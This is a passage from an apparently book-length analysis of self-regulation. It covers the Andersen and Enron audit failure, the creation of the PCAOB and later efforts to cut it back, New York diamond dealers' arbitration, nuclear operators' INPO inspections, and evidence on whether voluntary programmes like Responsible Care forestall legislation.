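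In theory, reputation should have kept Andersen honest, because the firm had little to gain by risking its whole business to please Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000 for auditing and consulting, less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit, David Duncan, worked in Houston, where Enron was the office's biggest client, and his career depended on keeping it. Most of the gain from giving way to Enron went to Duncan and his Houston colleagues, while the loss would fall on some 85,000 people at the firm worldwide.

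Around the end of 2001, Deloitte & Touche finished Andersen's regular peer review and gave the firm a clean opinion. Reviewers didn't examine audits in litigation, which by then included Enron's. Even so, Andersen passed the profession's main safeguard just as investors were learning about the worst audit failure in decades, for which it was responsible.

Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, hundreds of clients left, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies years earlier. The loss of clients was a severe reputational punishment, but it came only after investors had lost their money. It also wasn't purely private, because clients had to worry that a convicted firm would lose the right to audit them.

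On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new privately funded body to monitor and discipline auditors. He had worked it out in private talks with the Institute and the five largest firms. Nobody had consulted the Public Oversight Board, despite repeated assurances that it would be consulted. Three days later its members voted to disband. Bowsher compared their decision to an auditor's resignation after a fundamental disagreement with a client. The members thought that if they stayed on, the public would wrongly believe somebody was still overseeing the profession.

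Bowsher told the senators that Burton and Williams had been right to worry in 1978. He asked Congress for a new overseer with legal powers, independent of the accounting firms and supervised by the SEC.

Congress might still have passed a weaker law. The House passed a mild bill in April, and in mid-June the Senate Banking Committee approved a stricter one from its chairman, Paul Sarbanes. A week later WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 votes to 0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on 30 July.

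### The public board

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has far more power than the similarly named Public Oversight Board. Any firm that audits an American public company must register with it. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, sends its own staff to inspect firms, and can fine firms and individuals or ban them from auditing public companies.

| | Peer review, 1977–2002 | PCAOB, since 2002 |
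|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Another accounting firm, chosen by the firm under review | PCAOB staff |
| Frequency | Usually every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, otherwise at least every three years |
| Auditing standards | Written by the Institute | Written by the PCAOB, with SEC approval |
| Evidence | Depended on cooperation | Firms must hand it over or face penalties |
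| Harshest penalty | Expulsion from the Institute | Ban from auditing public companies, with fines |
| Source of money | Accounting firms | Mainly a compulsory fee on public companies |

Congress also made the PCAOB's investigation files confidential, so its investigators don't have to wait for lawsuits to end. In 2000 the panel had thought the profession was unlikely to get such a law in the foreseeable future. Congress passed it two years later, after two enormous frauds.

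The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints and removes its five members, approves its standards and budget, and can change its penalties. Only two members may be certified accountants. A fee on companies funds the PCAOB, so the accounting firms it inspects can no longer stop an unwelcome review by withholding their dues. Its 2026 budget of $362.1 million is about seventy times the cap on the old Board's budget, before adjusting for inflation. The two budgets cover different work, though, because accounting firms carried out the reviews at their own expense under the old system, while the PCAOB employs its own inspectors.

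This was the replacement of a private overseer, and it covered the auditing standards as well as inspection and discipline.

### What the inspectors changed

The PCAOB does not give each firm an overall opinion, as peer reviewers did. Its public reports describe the audits in which inspectors found serious faults, without naming the companies audited. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months.

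Peer review was weak as a form of discipline, but it gave clients information they could use. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after clean peer review opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients didn't respond to the PCAOB's reports in the same way. They concluded that people knew less about the quality of audit firms after the PCAOB replaced peer review. This makes it harder for reputation to work.

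Other research suggests that inspection improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the Act. Those that left had worse review and inspection records than those that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive. Public inspection may therefore work partly by driving out bad auditors that could operate under peer review.

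*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must be registered, but some governments refused to let American inspectors in. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that clients might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits than those who couldn't. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections began.

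That is good evidence that inspection is better than no inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection is better than peer review. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) come closer to testing that in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. Inspections reached different auditors and company years at different times, so they could compare companies already under the new regime with those not yet under it. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once the regime applied, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The gradual start helps separate the effect of inspections from the many other changes the Sarbanes–Oxley Act made at the same time, including to the penalties for executives who sign false accounts.

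Nemit Shroff, an accounting professor at MIT who sits on a PCAOB advisory group, gives the board much of the credit for the general absence of huge American accounting failures since Enron and WorldCom (*Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*, The Wall Street Journal). His inference is reasonable, but failures of that size were also rare before 2002, so their absence alone can't prove it.

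Critics reply that inspection has distortions of its own. In 2024 PCAOB staff inspected 930 audits at 232 firms. Drawing on more than four years on the board, a former member argues in an article for the Cato Institute that in those inspections, staff often recorded a deficiency because an auditor couldn't document a particular step, even when the auditor had reached the right conclusion by other means. Auditors then learn to produce paperwork, in the former member's view. As evidence, the article cites a rise in the deficiencies inspectors find at a time when companies have been correcting their published accounts less often.

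The two trends don't settle the matter. If inspectors make auditors more careful, fewer companies should need corrections, but inspectors might still find more faults by looking harder or applying stricter standards. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate doesn't describe the average audit. And a company corrects its accounts only if somebody notices the mistake. Still, a regulator that counts missing documents can easily reward the wrong things, and the critics have a clearer case on enforcement. Between January 2022 and March 2025, about 27 per cent of the PCAOB's enforcement orders dealt with minor matters such as late forms, and these orders brought in only 6 per cent of the fines.

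The wider Act has drawbacks as well. Under section 404(b), many companies must pay an auditor to check their internal financial controls as well as their accounts. Representative Ann Wagner put the cost at more than $1 million a year for some companies when she opened the hearing published in the House Financial Services Committee's *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). The accounting professor Abigail Allen testified at the same hearing that she and two colleagues had found less innovation after the Act at young companies, those still investing heavily in new products and not yet generating cash. These companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents, which other inventors cited less often. Allen's team found that financial reporting improved at mature companies, but found no improvement at the young ones to offset these losses.

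These results concern the audit of internal controls and do not directly show whether the PCAOB should inspect auditors. Representative Brad Sherman, who had voted on the original Act, defended both the audits and the inspections by comparing their cost with the losses of Enron and WorldCom investors, which he thought totaled well over $200 billion.

### The attempts to abolish the board

In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. Republican leaders put the plan into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The plan would also have stopped the SEC from collecting the company fee that funded most of the PCAOB's budget. To take on the extra duties, the SEC asked for up to $100 million, about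 a quarter of the PCAOB's spending.

The PCAOB survived because of a Senate procedural rule. The bill containing the plan to eliminate it needed only a simple majority, but measures that had little to do with the budget needed 60 votes. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan was such a measure, and it was very unlikely to get 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*). The ruling did not address whether the PCAOB was worth keeping.

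The SEC could remove the board's members without Congress. In July 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act had let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, ruling that it put the members too far beyond the president's control. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will, and it used this power to remove another chair in 2021, under a Democratic president.

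In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, chairman of the PCAOB and appointed three other new members. It kept only one existing member, George Botic (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). That month the SEC approved a PCAOB budget 9.4 per cent smaller than the previous year's. In his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), Atkins called the cut an initial step in returning the board to its core mission. According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's blog post *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, inspections lost $6 million and enforcement $4 million. The chair's salary fell by 52 per cent.

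These cuts weaken one of the critics' arguments. The former board member writing for Cato complains that the PCAOB's budget had grown by 40 per cent in four years and that the SEC's power to approve it had proved ineffective. But once the SEC wanted a smaller budget, it got one on its first attempt.

Enforcement was already falling in 2025, when the PCAOB completed 37 actions, a drop of 27 per cent and the fewest since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The change of leadership partway through the year may have slowed this work regardless of policy, but the new board has also adopted a policy of narrower enforcement and plans to concentrate on misconduct that does investors measurable financial harm.

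Some of the new board's other changes give the firms back part of their old role. In April 2026 Logothetis said that inspectors should use each firm's own internal assessments to find its riskiest clients, which he said might allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). In August the board was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn reported (*PCAOB reorganizes investor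 advocate and other offices*, 2026).

Wagner and three colleagues tried again to abolish the board in June 2026, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026). The bill addresses one of the main objections to the earlier plan. According to the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner's *Section-by-Section*, the PCAOB would close two years after the bill became law, and a new office under the SEC's chief accountant would take over its rules, records and inspections. Companies would keep paying the fee, which would fund the new office.

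Both plans would formally move audit oversight further into the state, from a nonprofit corporation to a government agency, and neither would bring back peer review. The practical effect would depend on money and staff. When the Journal asked Bill Gradison, a founding PCAOB member and former Republican congressman, about an SEC takeover, he said the question was "what are they going to do less".

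The PCAOB has kept shrinking in the meantime. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027. If the SEC agrees, the board will have about 12 per cent less to spend than in 2025, although Congress has not changed the board's duties.

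## Private systems that lasted in diamonds and nuclear power

Merchant law, credit reporting and auditing all ended in statutes, but two American industries built private systems that no statute has replaced. Diamond dealers in New York take their disputes to a club tribunal that relies mainly on reputation. Nuclear power companies inspect one another through an institute they founded in 1979, with a federal regulator as a backstop.

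### Why diamond dealers avoid the courts

Diamond dealers often hand over stones weeks before they are paid. In the early 1990s the mining company De Beers controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. It sold them in boxes at ten viewings a year and wanted payment within seven days, but a buyer needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and resell the stones. Dealers therefore sold to each other on thirty or sixty days' credit. A handshake and the Yiddish words *mazel u'broche* ("luck and blessing") made the deal binding.

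Diamond dealers could have written contracts that a court would enforce. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) points out that they already filled in weight slips and bills of sale, so a standard contract would have cost them little more. She argues that they avoided the legal system because of the damages a court would award and how long it would take to award them.

Suppose Saul sells a stone for $100,000 on credit and the buyer doesn't pay. A New York court might take three years to award him $100,000 with interest. In the meantime he has little cash and no easy access to a bank loan, so he misses stones he would have bought and may default on his own debts to other dealers. The court will usually treat the profits he lost on those stones as too speculative to compensate. A lawsuit would also expose his business to the public, in a trade where dealers hide even the names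 of their suppliers.

Richman's *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006) gives a more basic reason. Diamonds are tiny, valuable everywhere and hard to trace, so a dishonest buyer can leave the country with them and sell them, and even a perfect court would then have nobody to collect from.

Why diamond dealers use private arbitration affects whether other industries would do the same. Richman observes in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that if private arbitration is simply faster and more expert than a court, many industries could adopt it. If dealers use it because courts can't catch a thief, few other industries, and perhaps none, need to abandon the courts so completely.

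### The club and its arbitrators

The Diamond Dealers Club of New York had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it, and usually a waiting list. An applicant needed two years in the industry. The club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object, and then kept him on probation for two years. He also had to promise to bring any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. If he sued instead, the club could fine or expel him, and the court would refuse to hear the case.

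A member with a complaint pays a small fee and must first try conciliation. If that fails, a panel of elected members hears the case and rules within ten days, without giving reasons. The loser can appeal to five other arbitrators but must pay three times the original fee and put up security for the whole award. Members brought about 150 disputes a year, and only 30 to 40 went to judgment. Some dealers told Bernstein they settled because the arbitrators were unpredictable and tended to split the difference.

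The arbitrators aren't limited to the losses a court would recognise. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made the accuser apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the dispute secret. If he hasn't paid after ten working days, it posts his photograph and the decision on its wall and notifies the other clubs in a world federation that then had twenty members. As in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, a trader who pays what he owes keeps his good reputation.

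When arbitrators keep their reasons secret, other dealers can misjudge how serious an offence is. In one case, a dealer sold a stone without revealing a treatment that hid its flaws. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer wouldn't have asked about it. They meant to punish the next offender heavily, but they published no explanation, so anyone who heard about the fine through gossip could conclude that the offence was minor.

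### What a dealer loses

Expulsion cut a dealer off from his supply. Club members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and membership of one bourse gave access to all the others. An expelled dealer could reapply after two years, but only as a new applicant behind a long waiting list.

The club nevertheless preferred suspension, because a suspended dealer wants to come back, while an expelled one may feel he has nothing to lose by suing the club. Its bankruptcy rules work similarly. Ordinary bankruptcy law can release a debtor from part of what he owes, but the club requires a bankrupt dealer to arrange to repay all of it, and may then readmit him.

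A winner can also ask a New York court to confirm an award, which makes it as enforceable as the court's own judgment. The court checks only whether the procedure was fair. Winners rarely needed to do this, because the filing would publicise the debt and club rules added 15 per cent for the winner's legal costs. Bernstein takes this as evidence that reputation, rather than the threat of a court, made dealers pay. She also reports that dealers said they offered the same terms to non-members, whom the club couldn't force into arbitration. This is only their own account, though, and some dealers had left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it had no arbitration.

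Reputation is less effective at keeping brokers honest. A broker who sells $1 million of someone else's stones for a 1 per cent commission earns $10,000, so he would need a hundred such sales to earn as much as he could by stealing the stones once. Posting a cheat's photograph on a wall doesn't deter a broker who plans never to trade again.

Richman explains their honesty by dividing the trade into two groups. Dealers and jewellery manufacturers mostly belong to family firms. An older dealer introduces his young relatives and promises to cover any losses they cause, and they inherit his good name along with the business. This addresses the last-deal problem that the cloth seller faced. A dealer close to retirement still has a reason to be honest, because his children's future trade depends on it.

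Many brokers and cutters are ultra-Orthodox Jews who earn little and hope their sons will study religion instead of entering the trade. They would lose their place in the community if they stole. Religious leaders can deny an offender honours in the synagogue or places for his children at a good school, and his standing affects whom his children can marry. In rare cases, a rabbinical court can exclude him altogether. Lee Benham's Independent Institute review of Richman's later book recounts that Richman asked a fairly poor man holding millions of dollars' worth of stones why he didn't just leave with them, and the man replied, "Where would I go?"

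If family and religious ties make the diamond trade possible, other close communities should be able to run it too, and the Jains of Palanpur do. They are a small religious minority from a village in Gujarat who run family firms across several countries and control India's largest diamond companies. Antwerp had twenty-five Jain families in 1937, and Jains now dominate the city's diamond trade. Their success suggests that the system depends on strong communities and family firms rather than on anything particular to Judaism.

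This kind of order excludes honest people who lack the right family ties. Gulati and Weidemaier (2017), in *Commerce Without Law*, note that Richman also found such groups secretive, hostile to outsiders, unwilling to innovate and vulnerable to capture by insiders. They also ask how far a monopolist makes private enforcement possible. De Beers clearly helped in diamonds. It gave better stones to buyers who followed its rules. When new cutting centres opened abroad, the world federation, backed by De Beers, told them they would get a steady supply of stones only if they set up bourses and accepted arbitration.

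### How the diamond system weakened

The club first ran into trouble when it punished something many dealers didn't think was wrong. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for telling the press that dealers had no ethics. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his published price list, which made it harder to overcharge. Rapaport sued, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated the club before dropping the matter. The club settled and took him back, and he later became one of its arbitrators.

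The case made the club wary of expulsion, its harshest penalty. By 1992 it expelled a member for ignoring an award only after a court had affirmed the decision, though it still posted the photographs. Lawyers now routinely attended hearings, and their presence made the arbitrators more reluctant to depart from New York law.

Growth also strained the system. As Indian merchants entered the trade from the 1980s, more deals took place between communities. A rabbinical court has no power over a Jain merchant, so each group has to punish its own members for cheating outsiders. Both groups have a motive to do this because a bad reputation would hurt all their members' business. But Richman thinks such enforcement gets harder as the groups grow and people know each other less well.

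The dealers also had little reason to police harm to people outside the trade. For decades they bought diamonds from warlords in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone and mixed them with other stones. When a campaign by Global Witness and other groups threatened to put buyers off engagement rings, the industry helped to create the Kimberley Process, agreed in 2002, under which governments certify where each shipment of rough stones comes from. The dealers accepted these official checks because their own system had never tried to protect the victims of those wars.

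*An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) reports that merchants have since come to trust each other less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. De Beers also began selling diamonds under its own brand, which bypasses the middlemen whose reputations once held the trade together. *De Beers Makes Sweeping Cuts to Its Elite Diamond-Buying Club* (Biesheuvel, 2026) reports that the company is reducing its chosen buyers from around 70 to between 45 and 50, compared with 150 to 200 when Bernstein wrote. The market for natural stones has slumped as synthetic ones have spread. Dealers who expect less future business have less to lose by cheating, so a slump could weaken the system even if gossip travels just as fast.

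The diamond trade shows that a private system can decline without the state taking it over. Diamond dealers mostly escaped the crowding out that Masten and Prüfer describe because courts could do little for them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. The cleanup cost about $1 billion. Other companies suffered too, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, paused new licences and ordered changes at plants across the country. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each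 Other* because an accident at one plant could ruin all the companies.

About every two years, a team of roughly twenty people, some from INPO and others on loan from other plants, spends two weeks at each plant. They watch control room crews, follow maintenance jobs and interview staff, and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is stricter than the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. In the audit profession's failed peer review system, by contrast, each firm chose and paid its own reviewer.

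INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it tells the heads of the companies how every plant has done when they meet each year. An executive with a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues whose opinion he is likely to care about and who know that his mistakes could cost them money.

Reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents through two insurance arrangements. If an accident exhausts a plant's ordinary insurance, the federal Price–Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a company that left INPO would have trouble insuring its reactors.

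The NRC can see INPO's evaluations, but the public generally can't. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the agency, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. Secrecy encourages plant staff to admit problems, but it also keeps people who live near a reactor from using its rating to pressure the owner, and researchers from checking whether the ratings predict trouble.

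### The regulator in the background

Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the chief executive left early in 1988. The company acted only after the NRC had stopped it from earning money at the plant.

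The NRC has relied on INPO in return. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant workers, but the NRC instead issued a policy statement that left training largely to INPO's accreditation programme. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this didn't satisfy the law, and in 1993 the NRC adopted a rule that made the training compulsory. INPO still accredits the training and does most of the checking.

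American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. The table gives federal figures for two measures. Capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce running at full power all year. Collective dose is the total radiation received by a plant's workers, measured in person-rem.

| Year | Average capacity factor | Average collective dose per reactor |
|---|---|---|
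| 1980 | 56% | About 790 person-rem |
| 1990 | 66% | About 330 person-rem |
| 2000 | 88% | About 120 person-rem |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare. The NRC was tightening its rules and inspections during the same years. Radiation exposure fell partly because plants finished the rebuilding work the NRC had ordered after the accident, and that work had exposed many workers.

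The timing of the gains in output also weakens the case for crediting INPO. The average capacity factor was only 58 per cent in 1985, after five years of evaluations, and it rose fastest in the 1990s. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that opening electricity markets to competition and combining plants under fewer owners raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent, mostly through shorter shutdowns. These changes account for some of the later improvement but not most of the rise since 1980.

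Neither measure directly shows the risk of a serious accident. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Both INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had visited during the years the damage took to develop. Two overseers can miss the same problem, particularly if both depend on what the plant tells them. Rees's account and the Peach Bottom case still make it likely that INPO improved how plants were run, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the NRC.

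### What let them last

| Condition | New York diamond trade | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, about 2,000, though grouped in close communities | Yes, a few dozen companies at the start |
| Repeated dealings | Frequent trade, with reputations passed to children | Plants that run for decades under shared insurance |
| Harm falls on members | Yes for unpaid debts, no for wars paid for with diamonds | Yes, since all owners pay for a major accident |
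| Costly exclusion | Loss of supply and, for some, of a community | Loss of insurance |
| Public body able to step in | Courts can confirm awards but can't catch a thief | The NRC can close a plant |

Diamond dealers traded with each other repeatedly, harm fell on the trade's own members, and exclusion was a serious penalty. The trade managed this without much help from the state. Its size was a handicap, which it overcame with bourses that spread news and communities that punished their own members. It never had a regulator that could take over when these failed, which may be why its arbitration could lose dealers' confidence without any public body stepping in to repair it.

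Backing from a regulator isn't enough to make a private system last, either. American auditors dealt with one another repeatedly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission backed their peer review system for twenty-five years. But a bad audit hurt investors first, and when Andersen collapsed, its rivals gained its clients. A nuclear company can't profit in that way from a meltdown at another company's plant, because it has to help pay for the accident and may have to close its own reactors.

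## Whether voluntary programmes delay legislation or prepare it

American accountants seem to have held off a law for a quarter of a century by setting up peer review in 1977. Toy makers' voluntary safety standard, by contrast, was already decades old when Congress made most of it compulsory in 2008. The accountants' case fits the theory that voluntary action satisfies the public and legislators, so a bill that might have passed never does. The toy makers' case fits another theory, that voluntary action makes legislation easier by giving legislators a tested standard and companies willing to support a law.

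### Cleaning up just enough

The best-known economic model of how voluntary action forestalls legislation is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). In the model, people harmed by pollution can campaign for a law, but campaigning takes time and money. Companies know this, so they cut pollution voluntarily until the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies a campaign.

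Suppose the factories around a lake emit 100 tons of a chemical, and each ton does $1 million of harm to local residents. A law would cut emissions to 50 tons, and a campaign to pass it would cost the residents $30 million. If the factories do nothing, the residents campaign, because the law would save them $50 million. But if the factories first cut 20 tons voluntarily, the law would remove only 30 more. It would then save the residents $30 million, which only equals the cost of the campaign, so they have no reason to campaign.

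| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut that prevents it | Pollution left |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 tons | 60 tons |
| $30 million | 20 tons | 80 tons |
| $50 million or more | None needed | 100 tons |

A law would leave 50 tons in every row. In the middle row, the residents end up $20 million better off with or without the law. If cleanup costs the factories $800,000 a ton, they spend $16 million instead of the $40 million the law would require, so they keep the whole benefit of avoiding the campaign. The lake is dirtier than it would be under the law, but nobody has spent $30 million on a political campaign. Maxwell and colleagues argue that, because of savings like these, self-regulation can leave society better off under some conditions.

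Economists had long studied companies that keep a competitor out of a market by making entry unprofitable. In this model, the public is the possible entrant, and companies keep it out of politics by treating it better.

The lake example assumes that the voluntary cuts last. A factory that has installed new equipment is unlikely to remove it, but a company can drop a promise about its conduct at any time. If it did, the residents would need a campaign after all, perhaps when the public had lost interest.

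The table also implies that companies should clean up more where people can organise easily. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Companies did reduce their releases more when membership grew. But conservation groups also sue polluters, embarrass them in the press and push officials to enforce existing laws. The test therefore shows that companies respond to organised pressure, but not that they prevented a law.

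### What people think after hearing about a voluntary programme

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action makes people want less regulation. They ran experiments on American voters, government officials, and environmental activists recruited through Audubon, a bird conservation society. They described voluntary environmental programmes to participants and asked about government regulation of the same problems, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

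Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The effect on activists is striking because they are the people most likely to organise a campaign. But the survey respondents answered just after reading a short description, and in a real dispute somebody would usually be telling them that the programme was too weak.

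A Swiss experiment suggests that such criticism would matter. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people before a national vote on how Swiss companies should behave abroad. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Hearing about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

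*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies on practices such as cage-free egg farming, which found that a company's announcement of a voluntary change could also raise support for a law requiring it. One possible reason is that people take the company's decision as evidence that the problem is real. The effect differed with people's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) similarly argues that a voluntary effort can change several of people's beliefs at once, including how serious they think the problem is, and that these changes can cancel out.

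Private efforts to change companies could delay a law even if the public still wanted one, because legislators may lose interest. In Druckman and Valdes (2019), *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, state legislators received a message from a constituent. When it mentioned efforts to change companies directly, legislators of both parties engaged less with the constituent, and Republicans became less likely to take action on the policy. Druckman and Valdes suggest that politicians expect less credit for solving a problem that activists and companies are already working on.

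### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the most thoroughly studied case. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

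The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered what companies should work on but set no targets. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody had to verify the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

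*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. There were 130 members in 1990, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal total for a plant of that size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far above or below it was.

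Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, concentrated on chemicals, or more polluting than others in the same line of business. The finding on pollution fits the idea that a company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference weakened and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. However, few companies changed their status, so that comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox also warn that members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

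The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and the improvement sped up after 1990. Most of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

In a later study of the early years, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

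The association was changing the programme by then. After King and Lenox's findings reached the press, an industry spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. King became more positive, and in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he describes evidence that participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

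Outside certification of the whole programme became compulsory in 2005, and its effect on pollution is unclear. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported in a draft that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' after the change, but in a later draft the fall was not statistically significant. The same association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities are under third-party audit and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017. These figures are not compared with those of non-members, and earlier comparisons of that kind were unfavourable to the programme.

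Responsible Care did help its members' reputations. King describes research that found it raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry, and Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that participants' troubles did to the rest of the industry. King and Lenox had anticipated this. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so their association has to protect the fish, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion.

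None of this stopped Congress from legislating at the time. In November 1990, thirteen months after the programme began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to control 189 hazardous air pollutants and create a federal board to investigate chemical accidents. Perhaps the amendments would have been tougher without Responsible Care, but nobody can know what Congress would otherwise have passed.

### Why leading companies may want a law

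A company that already meets a voluntary standard has usually paid to do so, while some of its competitors have not. Suppose a large toy maker uses safer paint that adds 50 cents to the cost of each toy. An importer that uses cheap paint can charge 50 cents less. A law requiring the safer paint would remove the importer's advantage and cost the toy maker nothing extra.

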